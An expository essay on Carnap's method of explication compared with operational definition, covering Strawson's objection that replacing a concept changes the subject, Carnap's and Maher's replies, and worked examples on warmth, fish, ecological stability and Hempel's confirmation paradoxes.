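# Carnapian explication and the objection that operational definitions change the subject

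## Operational definition and explication

In the philosophy of science, explication means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of it in 1950, in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. An operational definition makes a term exact by defining it through the procedure people use to test for the thing or measure it. Scientists need one or the other to measure something identified only by an everyday word, such as warmth, poverty or intelligence, because the everyday word is too vague to provide a rule for measurement.

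Both operational definition and explication give the investigator a new concept, often under the old word. In 1963 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that whoever answers a question about the new concept may have changed the subject. The objection applies to AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), since people read the scores as measures of "understanding" and "reasoning".

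### Defining a term by its test

In *The logic of modern physics*, the American physicist P. W. Bridgman (1927) wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Einstein's work led him to this view. Physicists had talked about time and simultaneity for centuries without suspecting a problem, until relativity showed that the concepts did not fit bodies moving at high speed. Bridgman blamed definitions that list properties. Newton's absolute time, for instance, "flows equably without regard to anything external", and nothing guarantees that anything in nature has that property. If physicists instead define a concept by what they do when they apply it, no later experiment can show that the concept corresponds to nothing.

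His worked example is length. To find the length of a house lot, someone lays a measuring rod along it, marks where the far end falls, moves the rod up to the mark and repeats. The length is the number of times the rod is laid down. He thought a full description would fill a treatise, since the rod must be at its standard temperature, must not be a magnet, and so on. On this view, the concept of length contains only that procedure.

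There are two sensible ways to measure the length of a moving street car. One is to board it with a metre stick and proceed as before. In Einstein's procedure, observers with synchronized clocks stand along the track. The two who are level with the ends of the car at a chosen instant note their positions, then measure the distance between those positions. The car's speed changes the result of Einstein's procedure but, within experimental error, not that of the first. Bridgman sees no paradox here because he holds that two sets of operations define two concepts, which strictly should have different names.

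Bridgman applied the rule strictly. A surveyor cannot lay rods across a county, so he measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points through a theodolite (a telescope that measures angles) and calculates the rest, assuming that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry. Astronomers cannot use angles for the more distant stars, so they rely on rougher inferences, such as estimating a star's brightness from its spectrum. For Bridgman, then, the "length" between two goal posts and the "length" between two stars are different concepts. Physicists keep one word because it is convenient and because they have found no numerical difference, within experimental error, between tape and theodolite results. But Bridgman thought that anyone introducing new operations should choose ones that agree with the old ones, within experimental error, wherever both apply.

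Psychologists had a version of operational definition before Bridgman's book appeared. In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring remarked that intelligence is what the tests test. This works as an operational definition because a person's total score on the test determines how intelligent, in this sense, the person is. By Bridgman's standard, though, it is a little loose. There are many intelligence tests, and if each has its own tasks and scoring, each defines a different concept.

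Operationalism initially had many advocates among working physicists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). In its original form, it is hard to defend as a theory of meaning. In *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, published by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, the psychologist B. F. Skinner judged that nobody could literally equate a concept with its operations, and complained that no equally explicit and satisfactory statement had replaced that view. Using operational definitions does not require accepting the theory, because a researcher can define a term by a test during a study without believing that the test captures everything people mean by the term.

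### Making the old concept clear enough to replace

Carnap starts from a vague concept, which he calls the explicandum, and keeps referring back to it. He calls the exact concept that replaces it the explicatum. Explication has two steps, and the first uses only informal language.

Carnap held that because the explicandum cannot be stated exactly at this stage, people must do everything they can to make its meaning at least practically clear, or the discussion that follows is a waste of time. A term's meaning is practically clear, he said, if a listener can correctly predict how the speaker would apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. He complained that philosophers very often break this requirement by asking "What is causality?" or "What is life?" or "What is justice?" and answering without first checking that the word is clear enough to start from.

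Clarifying the explicandum takes only some examples, some counterexamples, and a sentence or two of explanation. A speaker might say that by "salt" he means the stuff in the kitchen, not the wide class of compounds that chemists call salts. This remark identifies the concept to be replaced but does not yet explicate it. The explicatum that then replaces it is "sodium chloride". Similarly, someone who wants to explicate "true" will first set aside "a true friend" and "a true democracy", and say that he means the sense in which a statement or a report is true.

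Sometimes the first step reveals that speakers use one word for two concepts. *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology* (De Benedetto, 2023) recounts how Carnap found this with probability. The sentence "given the fossils, birds probably descend from dinosaurs" relates a hypothesis to a body of evidence. It does not describe how often birds descend from dinosaurs across a long series of worlds. The sentence "the probability of a six with this die is one in six" does describe a frequency, that of sixes in a long run of throws, and more throws could prove it wrong. Carnap named the two concepts probability₁ (degree of confirmation) and probability₂ (long-run relative frequency). He held that science needs both, and that two schools would stop disputing what probability "really" is once people saw that there were two explicanda.

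Even after this separation, "confirmation" turned out to be ambiguous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, sets out the two senses. P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before evidence E is obtained, and P(H | E) is its probability given E.

- E confirms H absolutely if P(H | E) > t, where t is some fixed threshold, say 0.9.
- E confirms H incrementally if P(H | E) > P(H).

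Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.30 strongly confirms it in the incremental sense, but still leaves it more likely false than true. Confusing incremental confirmation with high probability causes serious errors. In 1945, the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. One argument for this starts with any E and H that could both be true. The conjunction "H and E" entails E, and a hypothesis gains support when something it entails turns out to be true, so E confirms "H and E". But evidence that confirms a conjunction surely confirms each half of it, so E confirms H, however unrelated the two may be.

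Each move holds in one sense of "confirms" and fails in the other. The opening move holds for incremental confirmation, because P(H and E | E) exceeds P(H and E), provided that E was not certain beforehand and the conjunction had some probability to begin with. The closing move holds for absolute confirmation, because H can never be less probable than "H and E". The two moves can't be chained, because they rely on different senses. Carnap failed to keep these senses apart in places in his first edition, as he acknowledged in the preface to the second. He invented explication and was writing a book about confirmation, yet he still made this mistake, which shows that the clarifying stage is not a formality.

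### Stating the new concept

In the second step, Carnap asks for the informal glosses to give way to explicit rules for using the explicatum, for example a definition, in terms that already belong to a system of scientific concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* offers the planets as an easy case. Astronomers had found several objects that resembled the nine accepted planets, but without a binding definition nobody could say for certain which of them to count. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted one: a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto and kept the other eight.

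What entitles a definition like that to take over from the old concept? Carnap gave four requirements. I̲n̲ the English wording, as the philosopher James Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, quotes and reports it, they come to this:

1. *Similarity.* People must be able to use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have so far used the explicandum. The likeness need not be close, and Carnap allowed "considerable differences".
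2. *Exactness.* The rules of use must have an exact form, so that they bring the explicatum into "a well-connected system of scientific concepts".
3. *Fruitfulness.* The explicatum must help people to formulate many general statements. For an empirical concept these are laws, and for a logical concept they are theorems.
4. *Simplicity.* The explicatum should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

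The word "fish" illustrates Carnap's four requirements for an explication and shows that they can conflict. Before zoology, Carnap says, the word meant roughly an animal that lives in water, and people who called whales and seals fish were using it correctly. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap calls *piscis* to distinguish the two. It covers animals that live in water, are cold-blooded vertebrates and have gills throughout life. Herring and trout fall under both concepts, but whales and seals fall only under the older one, and Carnap concedes that the two classes do not even approximately coincide. *Piscis* is more exact because a zoologist can examine an animal for a backbone and gills and knows what applying each of those terms implies.

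But exactness alone did not settle the choice. Zoologists could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales, but animals that merely live in water have little else in common. Animals that meet the narrower definition share many other properties, so far more general statements hold of them. Zoologists therefore chose the narrower concept because it was more fruitful, even though it was less similar to the everyday one. Its definition was also a little less simple than "lives in water", which fits the low rank Carnap gave to simplicity. He observed that scientists introduce many complicated concepts that prove useful, and that simplicity matters mainly when several candidates are about equally fruitful.

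Carnap holds that zoologists changed a rule of language when they stopped classing whales as fish. They did not refute the old belief, since whales were fish in the old sense of the word, but discoveries about animals gave them a reason for the change. An explication is therefore always partly a matter of convention, since people could have drawn the line elsewhere, and partly a matter of fact, since one line yields more laws than another. An explicatum can itself be revised, and Justus points out that biologists have since changed their grounds for excluding whales, which are now chiefly descent rather than shared traits.

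Carnap distinguishes classificatory concepts (warm), comparative concepts (warmer than) and quantitative concepts (a temperature of 25 degrees). He guessed that they entered human speech in that order. Justus thinks Carnap had little evidence for this guess, but adds that detailed historical work on temperature agrees with it remarkably well.

The everyday comparison rests on how things feel, and feelings can conflict. If you hold one hand in iced water and the other in hot water for a minute, then put both in the same bowl of lukewarm water, it feels warm to one hand and cool to the other, though it has a single temperature. In most ordinary comparisons, the thing that feels warmer also has the higher temperature, which is enough similarity to meet the first requirement. When the two concepts disagree, people trust the thermometer. Carnap thought this was quite general, and that we have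 grown used to letting the scientific concept "overrule the prescientific one", in the phrase Justus quotes. Temperature also separates cases that no hand could tell apart. In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, the philosopher Georg Brun (2015) gives the example of one thing being 0.04 °F warmer than another.

Temperature makes "warmer" more exact. Once every body x has a temperature T(x), "x is warmer than y" becomes T(x) > T(y), and its logical properties follow from arithmetic: nothing is warmer than itself, and if x is warmer than y and y is warmer than z, then x is warmer than z. Carnap noted that the relation "at least as warm as" is enough to define both "equally warm" and "warmer": x and y are equally warm if each is at least as warm as the other, and x is warmer than y if x is at least as warm as y but y is not at least as warm as x. "Warmer" alone is not enough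 to define "equally warm", since there may be pairs that nobody knows how to compare. Assigning every body a temperature removes this difficulty, because any two numbers can be compared.

Temperature is a far more fruitful concept than the old concept of warmth. At constant pressure, the volume of a gas rises very nearly in proportion to its absolute temperature, and no such law connects the volume of a gas with how warm it feels. This law is also evidence of the concept's simplicity, because Carnap judged simplicity first by the form of a concept's definition and then by the form of the laws in which the concept appears.

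The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that three of Carnap's four requirements (exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity) concern only the new concept, the explicatum. They are virtues in any scientific term, whatever word it may have replaced. Only similarity ties the explicatum to the original concept, and Carnap let it give way where a less similar concept promised to be more fruitful.

### Why no explication is simply correct

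Carnap contrasted explication with questions such as what 3 times 5 is or what happens when an electric current passes through water. Those questions have exact terms, so an answer can be right or wrong. In explication, the concept to be explicated (the explicandum) is inexact; if it were exact, nobody would need to explicate it. The problem therefore cannot be stated exactly, yet the solution must be exact. Carnap concluded that it makes no good sense to ask whether such a solution is right, but that one can ask whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than another.

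Ecology supplies a good instance. Naturalists spoke of a "balance of nature" long before ecology had a name, and Justus describes two quite different explicata that ecologists now use for a community's stability. One comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Let x(t) list the sizes of all the populations in a community at time t, and let xₑ be a state of equilibrium. The equilibrium is *Lyapunov stable* if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that

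|x(t₀) − xₑ| < δ implies |x(t) − xₑ| < ε for all t ≥ t₀.

In words: if a disturbance at time t₀ is small enough, the community stays as near to equilibrium as you like from then on. The ecologist David Tilman proposed the other in 1999. It uses field records of the biomass Bᵢ of each species i, and divides the average total biomass by the standard deviation of that total:

stability = Σ mean(Bᵢ) / √( Σ Var(Bᵢ) + Σ Cov(Bᵢ, Bⱼ) ), where the last sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j.

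A community whose total biomass fluctuates little from one survey to the next gets a high value.

Both definitions are exact, but they are fruitful for different kinds of work. The Lyapunov condition gives ecologists a well-developed body of theory for analysing models, but applying it strictly to a real meadow would require either an accurate model of the meadow, which they usually lack, or observations over an indefinite time. Fieldworkers can estimate Tilman's ratio from their records. The question of which definition captures what stability *really* is has no answer, but ecologists can reasonably ask which is better for comparing two plots over ten summers.

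As De Benedetto says, one can still tell good explications from bad ones, given a purpose. Fruitfulness is partly a matter of fact, because general statements either hold of the animals in a proposed class or they don't. It is less clear how to add up an explication's merits. Carnap did not specify how similar an explicatum must be to the explicandum, or how to count general statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that counting them is difficult because anyone can turn one such statement into indefinitely many by trivial changes of wording. The requirements are themselves somewhat inexact, which is a problem for a theory that asks for exactness, but it does less harm when people compare two actual candidates than when they want a score for a single one.

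### What each procedure requires

A test procedure can itself serve as an explicatum. Brun mentions that mineralogists explicate hardness by scratch tests, as on the Mohs scale, where the harder of two minerals is the one that scratches the other. Thermometer readings serve the same purpose for "warmer". Because the same sentence about a thermometer may come from either operational definition or explication, one cannot tell the two apart from the finished definition. They differ in what the person offering the definition has to show.

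| | Operational definition | Explication |
|---|---|---|
| What does one start from? | A procedure that others can repeat | A vague concept, made practically clear by examples |
| Must the rules of use be exact? | Yes, as instructions for the test | Yes, and they must connect the term with other concepts |
| Must the new concept resemble the old one? | No | Yes, in most cases of use |
| Must it help to state general laws or theorems? | No | Yes |
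| Must it be simple? | No | As far as the other requirements allow |

The column for operational definitions describes only the bare procedure, which is a little unfair to Bridgman, who asked that new operations agree with old ones where both apply. But this only ties each measurement to an earlier one, so it does not help if the first operation in the series had nothing to do with the word. Bridgman also remarked that Einstein chose his operations partly for mathematical convenience, so he knew that physicists prefer useful definitions, but he did not make usefulness a condition of having defined something.

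An operational definition can be precise and repeatable and still miss the concept it is meant to define. Suppose a study defines intelligence as a person's time over 100 metres, with shorter times meaning greater intelligence. This is an excellent definition by operational standards. The track has a standard length, the stopwatch reads to a hundredth of a second, and two strangers who follow the instructions will get nearly the same number. Few psychological tests come close to that precision. If someone objects that this is not intelligence, a defender can reply that it is in this study, because the study defines it that way, and purely operational criteria give the critic no grounds to object further.

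Defining intelligence by 100-metre sprint time fails the first requirement of an explication, similarity to the explicandum. People asked for clear cases of intelligence in the clarifying step will mention somebody who learns quickly or understands a new problem, and many of the people they mention could not run 100 metres at all. Sprint time ranks a fit twenty-year-old above nearly every elderly mathematician. It therefore could not replace the word "intelligence" in most of its ordinary uses, or even in many.

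The sprint meets the requirements of exactness and simplicity. It is also moderately fruitful, because sprint times enter into general statements about age, training and muscle. Those statements make sprint time a good concept for sports science but do not help an inquiry into intelligence. Multiplying the sprint time by the number of letters in the runner's surname is also a repeatable procedure with an exact result, but it fails on fruitfulness outright, because the product is unlikely ever to appear in a law.

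Boring's definition is a much more serious candidate than either. Carnap himself listed IQ among the quantitative concepts of science, alongside length and temperature. But anyone who offers test scores as an explicatum must show that the scores mostly agree with the judgements people make when they call one another intelligent, and that the scores enter into general statements that were not available before. The phrase "what the tests test" establishes neither claim, and evidence could count for or against each. As Justus notes, Carnap also allowed that some psychological concepts may have no adequate quantitative explicatum, in which case researchers should look for a fruitful comparison or a classification.

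## Strawson's objection and Carnap's reply

Strawson's objection appeared in 1963 in the Library of Living Philosophers volume on Carnap, which contains essays on Carnap's work and his replies to them. Strawson's essay, "Carnap's Views on Constructed Systems versus Natural Languages in Analytic Philosophy", compares two ways of clarifying a concept, explication and Strawson's own method of describing in detail how people use the ordinary word.

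Strawson accepted that scientists may use explication to replace a loose concept with an exact one whenever that suits the science. Schroeder and Preston (2019), who take his side in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, stress this concession. He objected to philosophers who offer the exact concept to someone puzzled by the everyday one. He wrote that this is like offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

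Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, complains that commentators have reduced Strawson's objection to the slogan that explication "changes the subject". He finds two separate arguments in Strawson's essay, both of which depend on Strawson's view of what a philosophical problem is.

### What solving a philosophical problem takes

For Strawson, a typical philosophical problem begins when someone thinks about familiar concepts and reaches a conclusion that seems paradoxical or "unacceptably strange". Pinder's example is an old argument about dreams. Some dreams are indistinguishable from waking experience, so you could be having your present experience in a dream. You therefore don't know that you are not dreaming, so you don't know that you are sitting in a chair. Each step looks fine, but surely you do know that you are sitting in a chair.

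If an argument concludes that you don't know something, insisting that you do does not solve the problem. Strawson asks the philosopher to show which step of the argument is faulty, or why its conclusion is acceptable after all, and also to explain why things seemed otherwise. The objection rests mostly on this second demand, because a philosopher can easily get rid of a puzzling argument without learning what was wrong with it.

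Strawson's case against explication concerns puzzles of this kind, though he thought philosophers had other tasks too, such as explaining why creatures like us have the concepts we do.

### When the new concept is built for science

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach has since named the two sorts of replacement that Strawson considers. In *Carnapian* explication, the new concept should be as fruitful for science as possible, and it need resemble the old one only as far as fruitfulness allows. Zoologists did this when they excluded whales from "fish". In *Oppenheimian* explication, resemblance comes first, and the new concept is as fruitful as resemblance allows. Schupbach named this kind after Paul Oppenheim, who worked on the concept of factual support with John Kemeny in 1952.

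Strawson's argument against Carnapian explication, as a way of solving philosophical problems, runs roughly as follows:

1. A typical philosophical problem is a paradox or perplexity that arises when people reflect on the concepts they use.
2. To solve it, one must show which step went wrong (or why the conclusion is acceptable) and why it seemed otherwise.
3. The kind of concept people have depends on what they use it for. Everyday concepts serve many purposes, and puzzles arise from those uses.
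4. A concept designed for science serves fewer purposes, so the puzzle does not arise when someone restates it with the new concept.
5. The failure of the restated puzzle to arise does not show which step of the original went wrong, or why that step seemed sound.
6. So replacing the everyday concept with the scientific one does not solve the problem. It changes the subject.

Strawson supports the third step by listing nonscientific uses of language: pleading in court, judging one another's characters, and describing how things look and feel. Pinder supplies the fourth step, which Strawson never quite states. This step is the most open to doubt, because a concept designed for science may not be free of the old puzzle.

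Strawson illustrates the argument with Carnap's own pair of concepts, warmth and temperature. He asks whether an object that feels warm to one man and cold to another must really be neither. Pinder turns the question into an argument about a plate:

1. The plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke.
2. Nothing can be both warm and cold.
3. There is no reason to say that just one of them is wrong.
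4. So the plate is neither warm nor cold, and has no property of that sort.

Anyone who has burned a finger on a plate will find the conclusion hard to accept. We can restate the argument in terms of temperature. Jessica guesses that the plate is at 35 °C, Luke guesses 20 °C, and a thermometer reads 34 °C. The third step is now plainly false, because the reading gives us a reason to say that Luke, not Jessica, is badly wrong, and nobody is tempted to conclude that the plate has no temperature.

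But the original puzzle was about whether the plate is cold, not about its temperature. The result does not settle that puzzle, because Luke can be wrong about the temperature without being wrong to call the plate cold. If he has just had his hands in very hot dishwater, he could accept the reading of 34 °C and still say, with some justification, that the plate is cold. Pinder suggests that people may use "warm" both for a quality of the object and for the sensation it gives them, whereas "temperature" covers only the quality of the object.

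Even if Luke were wrong to call the plate cold, we would still lack an explanation of why siding with neither of them seemed so reasonable. On this point Pinder quotes Justus, who says that "desertion does not constitute illumination".

The argument applies only when someone drops the old concept. A physicist who introduces temperature but continues to talk about warmth neither hides nor solves the puzzle.

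A more promising solution, which an anonymous referee suggested to Pinder, is that "warm" has two senses. If it describes the plate, the third step fails, because there is then reason to say that one of the two people is wrong. If it describes a person's sensation, the second step fails, because the plate can be warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. The argument seems sound because the reader switches between the two senses without noticing. Pinder sets the suggestion aside and assumes that "warm" expresses a single concept, but if the suggestion is right, it meets both of Strawson's demands without a thermometer.

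### When the new concept stays close to the old one

An Oppenheimian explication of warmth would avoid the charge of changing the subject. Pinder imagines a theorist who defines a new concept, *warm′*. An object is warm′ if a typical healthy person at room temperature would have a certain sensation on touching it. Jessica and Luke cannot both have the typical person's sensation, so there is now reason to say that one of them is wrong. The theorist can also explain why neither seemed wrong, since both are healthy and seem to have an equal claim to be typical. If this is correct, it solves the puzzle by Strawson's own standard.

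Strawson would accept that, but he would deny that the new concept deserves much of the credit:

1. A constructed concept can shed light on a puzzle about an ordinary concept only if someone shows where the two agree and where they differ.
2. To show that, one must accurately describe how the ordinary concept works.
3. The description may resolve the puzzle on its own.
4. So the constructed concept is at most an aid.

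In the plate example, the theorist had to notice that people tie "warm" to what a typical person would feel. Once she has noticed this, she can explain the puzzle without defining warm′. Strawson called such observations "extra-systematic remarks" because they are made in ordinary words and do not belong to the constructed system. He said they are "just what give life and meaning to the whole enterprise". He allowed that comparing the ordinary concept with a constructed one may be a great help. Schroeder and Preston think the comparison helps mainly where the two differ, because the contrast brings out peculiarities of the ordinary concept that give rise to puzzles.

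Schupbach's own work shows what a careful linking remark can look like. He wanted a measure of how well a hypothesis h explains some evidence e, and he proposed

ℰ(e, h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)].

Suppose urn A holds three black balls and one white, urn B holds one black and three white, and a coin toss decides which urn to use. Someone draws a black ball. The probability that the urn is A is 0.75 given a black ball and 0.25 given a white one, so the explanation "the ball came from A" scores (0.75 − 0.25) / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.5. The explanation "the ball came from B" scores −0.5.

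Schupbach tested whether the measure matches what people ordinarily mean by showing participants a series of draws from one of two urns. He told them what each urn had held at the start but not which one he was using. After each draw, they marked on a line how good each of the two explanations was. On average, their marks were closer to the values of ℰ than to those of any rival measure he tried. This is decent evidence of similarity, at least in urn cases. But Pinder points out that Strawson could welcome this result. If someone used ℰ to resolve a puzzle about explanation, Strawson could still say that the puzzle was resolved mostly by studying how people judge explanations, and that this study belongs to the linking remarks.

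Whether this counts against explication depends partly on what explication includes. For Carnap, clarifying the old concept was the first step of the procedure. If the linking remarks are part of explication, then crediting the results to those remarks is no objection to it. Pinder recognizes this but thinks that where we draw the boundary is little more than a matter of terminology, and he seems right. Wherever we draw it, we can still ask whether the constructed concept adds anything to a good description of the ordinary one.

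### Carnap's reply

Carnap answered that he was "firmly convinced" that an explication in a technical language could help solve a philosophical problem. He compared natural language to "a crude, primitive pocketknife", which is useful for a hundred different purposes. For some purposes, a special tool such as a chisel or a microtome, which cuts very thin slices for the microscope, works better. Carnap argued that nobody would accuse a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly.

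Carnap wanted to keep ordinary language and replace its concepts only in particular contexts. *Explication Defended* (Maher 2007) collects passages from his reply that show this. A philosopher might propose, for instance, to use "or" only in its non-exclusive sense (one or the other or both) in certain philosophical discussions, while everyone goes on using it as before in daily life. Strawson had understood this, since he described the new concept as replacing the old one "for certain purposes".

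Maher defends explication but thinks the analogy fails. The bacteriologist escapes criticism because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife. Strawson was talking about people who want to understand an everyday concept. They are like someone who wants to know how to use the pocketknife properly, and Carnap has nothing to offer them.

Maher gives an example from Carnap's own field. Suppose someone asks whether a piece of evidence makes a hypothesis more probable, in the ordinary sense of "probable". A logician can define an exact mathematical function to stand in for probability. But the function helps only if we can infer from its values whether the hypothesis has become more probable *in the ordinary sense*, and Carnap did not explain how we could. Maher adds that Carnap cannot dismiss problems about ordinary language anyway, because a good explicatum must be similar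 enough to the old concept to replace it, and checking this requires understanding the old concept well.

The rejoinder succeeds against Carnap's use of the analogy, but many people do have the bacteriologist's kind of problem, and for them the new tool is enough. Pinder mentions the astronomers who redefined "planet". They wanted to classify the bodies they were finding in a principled way, not to work out why the everyday word was puzzling.

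Carnap also complained that Strawson assumed a sharp line between everyday and scientific concepts. Carnap said that the transition between them is gradual, and that precise expressions such as "at 4:30 P.M." and "temperature" often pass into everyday speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added that it is an accident that we grow up with the languages we have, since we can imagine people raised with very different ones. Ordinary language therefore has no special claim to be where all clarification must end.

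Schroeder and Preston reply that Strawson needs no sharp line, and this seems correct. His argument requires only that the new concept lack the uses that gave rise to the puzzle. People now use "temperature" at home to talk about ovens and fevers, but that does not help anyone with the plate.

Carnap also thought that many philosophical problems are products of imprecise wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap*, he believed they come from confusions in languages that people developed for practical life before there was any science. On this view, if such a problem disappears when worded precisely, we have lost nothing, because it was never genuine. Carnap wrote that people believe they know how to use everyday expressions but "often deceive themselves". His example was Zeno's paradoxes, ancient arguments that motion is impossible, which he blamed on a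 misinterpretation of the words for motion.

Schroeder and Preston answer that a philosopher made the misinterpretation. People who said that a runner had reached the end of the track were not confused. People can use a word well without being able to explain its meaning correctly, just as many fluent speakers cannot state the grammar of their own language.

A concept also doesn't have to cover every case that a philosopher can invent. Derek Parfit imagined a person who splits into two indiscernible copies. Schroeder and Preston think our concept of personal identity doesn't settle whether both copies are the original person, and that this is no defect, because nobody has needed an answer. They also doubt that Carnap could design concepts that generate no puzzles of their own in any philosophical context.

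These points refute the idea that ordinary speakers need rescuing, but part of Carnap's reply survives. If loose wording produced a particular puzzle, showing how it did so identifies the faulty step and explains why it seemed sound, which is what Strawson asks for. But Carnap would be wrong to infer that a problem was never genuine merely because nobody can state it in the new language. The puzzle about the plate disappears from a language with terms only for temperature, but so does every other question about how things feel. Carnap has to show, case by case, that the wording caused the problem.

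### Carnap's strongest case: two concepts of confirmation

Carnap could do so for confirmation. Separating the absolute sense of "confirms" from the incremental one blocks Hempel's result that every hypothesis confirms every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Carnap's treatment among the field's success stories.

A raffle shows how much the two concepts differ. You hold ticket 7 of 100, and one ticket will win. You then learn that the winning number is 20 or lower, so your ticket is now one of 20 that could win. In this example, the threshold for "likely" is 0.9.

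| Hypothesis H | P(H) before the news | P(H \| E) after the news | Does the news make H likely? | Does the news raise the probability of H? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You will win | 0.01 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| You will lose | 0.99 | 0.95 | Yes | No |

So the same news confirms in the incremental sense that you will win, and in the absolute sense that you will lose. Two people arguing about which hypothesis the news "really" confirmed could both be right.

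A fair coin and a fair die show where Hempel's argument fails. Let E be "the coin lands heads" and H be "the die shows six". Heads raises the probability of "H and E" from 1/12 to 1/6, so it incrementally confirms the conjunction. But the probability of H stays at 1/6, so heads does not incrementally confirm H, and the step from the conjunction to H fails. In the absolute sense, heads does not confirm even the conjunction, since 1/6 is far below the threshold of 0.9.

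Carnap seems to solve Hempel's problem rather than replace it. He shows which step fails on each reading, and he explains that the argument seemed sound because people use one word and each step is true in one of its senses. His solution therefore meets both of Strawson's demands. It has the same form as the referee's suggestion about "warm", and both work because they tell us something about the old word. Someone who stopped saying "confirms" and spoke only of P(H | E) would also avoid the absurd result, but wouldn't know why it had seemed to follow.

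Strawson could still claim much of the credit for his own method, since we can describe the ambiguity in plain English as the difference between making something likely and making it likelier, and that may be enough for a reader to see what went wrong. But the exact definitions add more than he allowed. With them, we can prove which steps hold in which sense for every choice of E and H, and calculate a case, like the coin and the die, where a step fails. Hempel was a careful logician who had been thinking hard about the word, so more attention to ordinary usage might not have revealed the ambiguity as clearly.

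The example also favours Carnap. "Confirmation", in the sense that concerned Hempel, is a term scientists use when they assess their theories, so a concept designed for science is more likely to preserve the term's uses than temperature is to preserve those of "warm". Schroeder and Preston still think that the probability account has changed the subject. In their view, confirming a scientific generalization means giving some reason to think that it reflects a law of nature, and evidence can raise the generalization's probability without giving any such reason.

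They illustrate this with ten throws of a fair die. The probability that all ten will be sixes is (1/6)¹⁰, or about one in 60 million. If the first nine throws come up six, it rises to 1/6. The hypothesis has gained an enormous amount of incremental confirmation, but the chance of a six on the tenth throw is still 1/6. Schroeder and Preston cite Nelson Goodman's remark that an instance confirms a hypothesis only if it makes other instances more credible. The nine sixes raise the probability of the hypothesis because they are nine of the ten outcomes it predicted, not because they make the tenth more credible.

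Schroeder and Preston make the same complaint about another of Hempel's puzzles. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". If an instance confirms a generalization, then a white shoe, which is a non-black non-raven, confirms that all ravens are black. The philosopher Paul Horwich accepts this conclusion. He says the shoe raises the hypothesis's probability by a negligible amount, and that the result seems paradoxical because people confuse negligible support with none.

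Schroeder and Preston reply that scientists use "confirms" alongside "disconfirms" and "is irrelevant to", whereas on the probability account almost nothing is irrelevant. They suspect that scientists would not count a red herring as evidence about ravens to any degree. And if you know that your wardrobe contains no birds, you already know that you won't find a white raven there, so you learn nothing when you don't.

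The wardrobe objection is weaker than it looks. If you already know that nothing in the wardrobe is a bird, seeing that one of the things in it is a white shoe should not change the probability that all ravens are black, so the shoe is irrelevant under the incremental concept too. And what scientists would count as evidence should be settled by a survey like Schupbach's rather than by suspicion.

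The example of the ten throws is harder to answer, and it also bears on Hempel's first puzzle. Heads raised the probability of "six and heads" only because heads was half of the conjunction, just as the nine sixes were most of the content of the hypothesis about ten throws. In Goodman's sense, then, heads never confirmed the conjunction, and Hempel's argument fails at its first step. On Carnap's incremental reading, that step is sound and the mistake comes later. So even in Carnap's best case, we can't tell which step misled people without knowing what they meant by "confirms" before anyone defined it.

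## How to judge whether a replacement changes the subject

If a logician proves something about an exact concept of confirmation, someone who asked about confirmation in the ordinary sense still needs a reason to think the proof bears on their question. Maher thought Carnap had never given such a reason, and tried to give one himself.

### Arguing from the new concept to the old

Maher imagines that we want to know whether an ordinary sentence S is true. A theorist replaces the vague concepts in S with exact ones, which gives a new sentence S′, and works out whether S′ is true. Maher agrees with Strawson that this alone does not tell us about S, but he thinks it can help in three ways:

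1. By trying to write S′, the theorist often discovers that S was ambiguous or incomplete.
2. If the new concepts have matched the old ones well in other cases, they will probably match here too. In that case S is probably true if S′ is true, and false if S′ is false.
3. The theorist can translate the proof or disproof of S′ back into ordinary terms. If it still seems sound, we have a direct argument for or against S.

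Maher's example is the French philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that finding something that is both F and G makes the law "All F are G" more probable. For instance, finding a black raven would make it more probable that all ravens are black. Maher follows Nicod in using "confirms" to mean "raises the probability of". When we try to define this exactly, we soon notice that whether evidence confirms a hypothesis depends on what else we know, which Nicod did not mention.

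The omission matters a great deal. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two aviaries, each with 1,000 birds, and leads you into one blindfolded. The north aviary has 10 ravens, all black. The south aviary has 200 ravens, 199 black and one white. When you take off the blindfold, the first bird you see, at random, is a black raven. The probability of that was 10/1,000 in the north aviary and 199/1,000 in the south one, so the probability that you are in the north aviary drops from 0.5 to 10/209, or about 0.05. Seeing a black raven has made it much less likely that all the ravens around you are black. If each aviary had 100 ravens, all black in the north and half of them white in the south, the same sighting would raise the probability that you are in the north aviary to about 0.67. The statistician I. J. Good used examples like the first one against Nicod.

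So Nicod's sentence was incomplete. Maher completed it by adding "given no background evidence", and called the result N. Hempel had argued that N is true, and Good had argued that it is false. In a 2004 paper, Maher defined an exact counterpart of confirmation and proved that the corresponding sentence N′ is false. He had already argued that his concept matches the ordinary one in other cases, which gave him some reason to think that N is false too. He also translated the proof back into ordinary terms, found that it made intuitive sense, and concluded that N is false.

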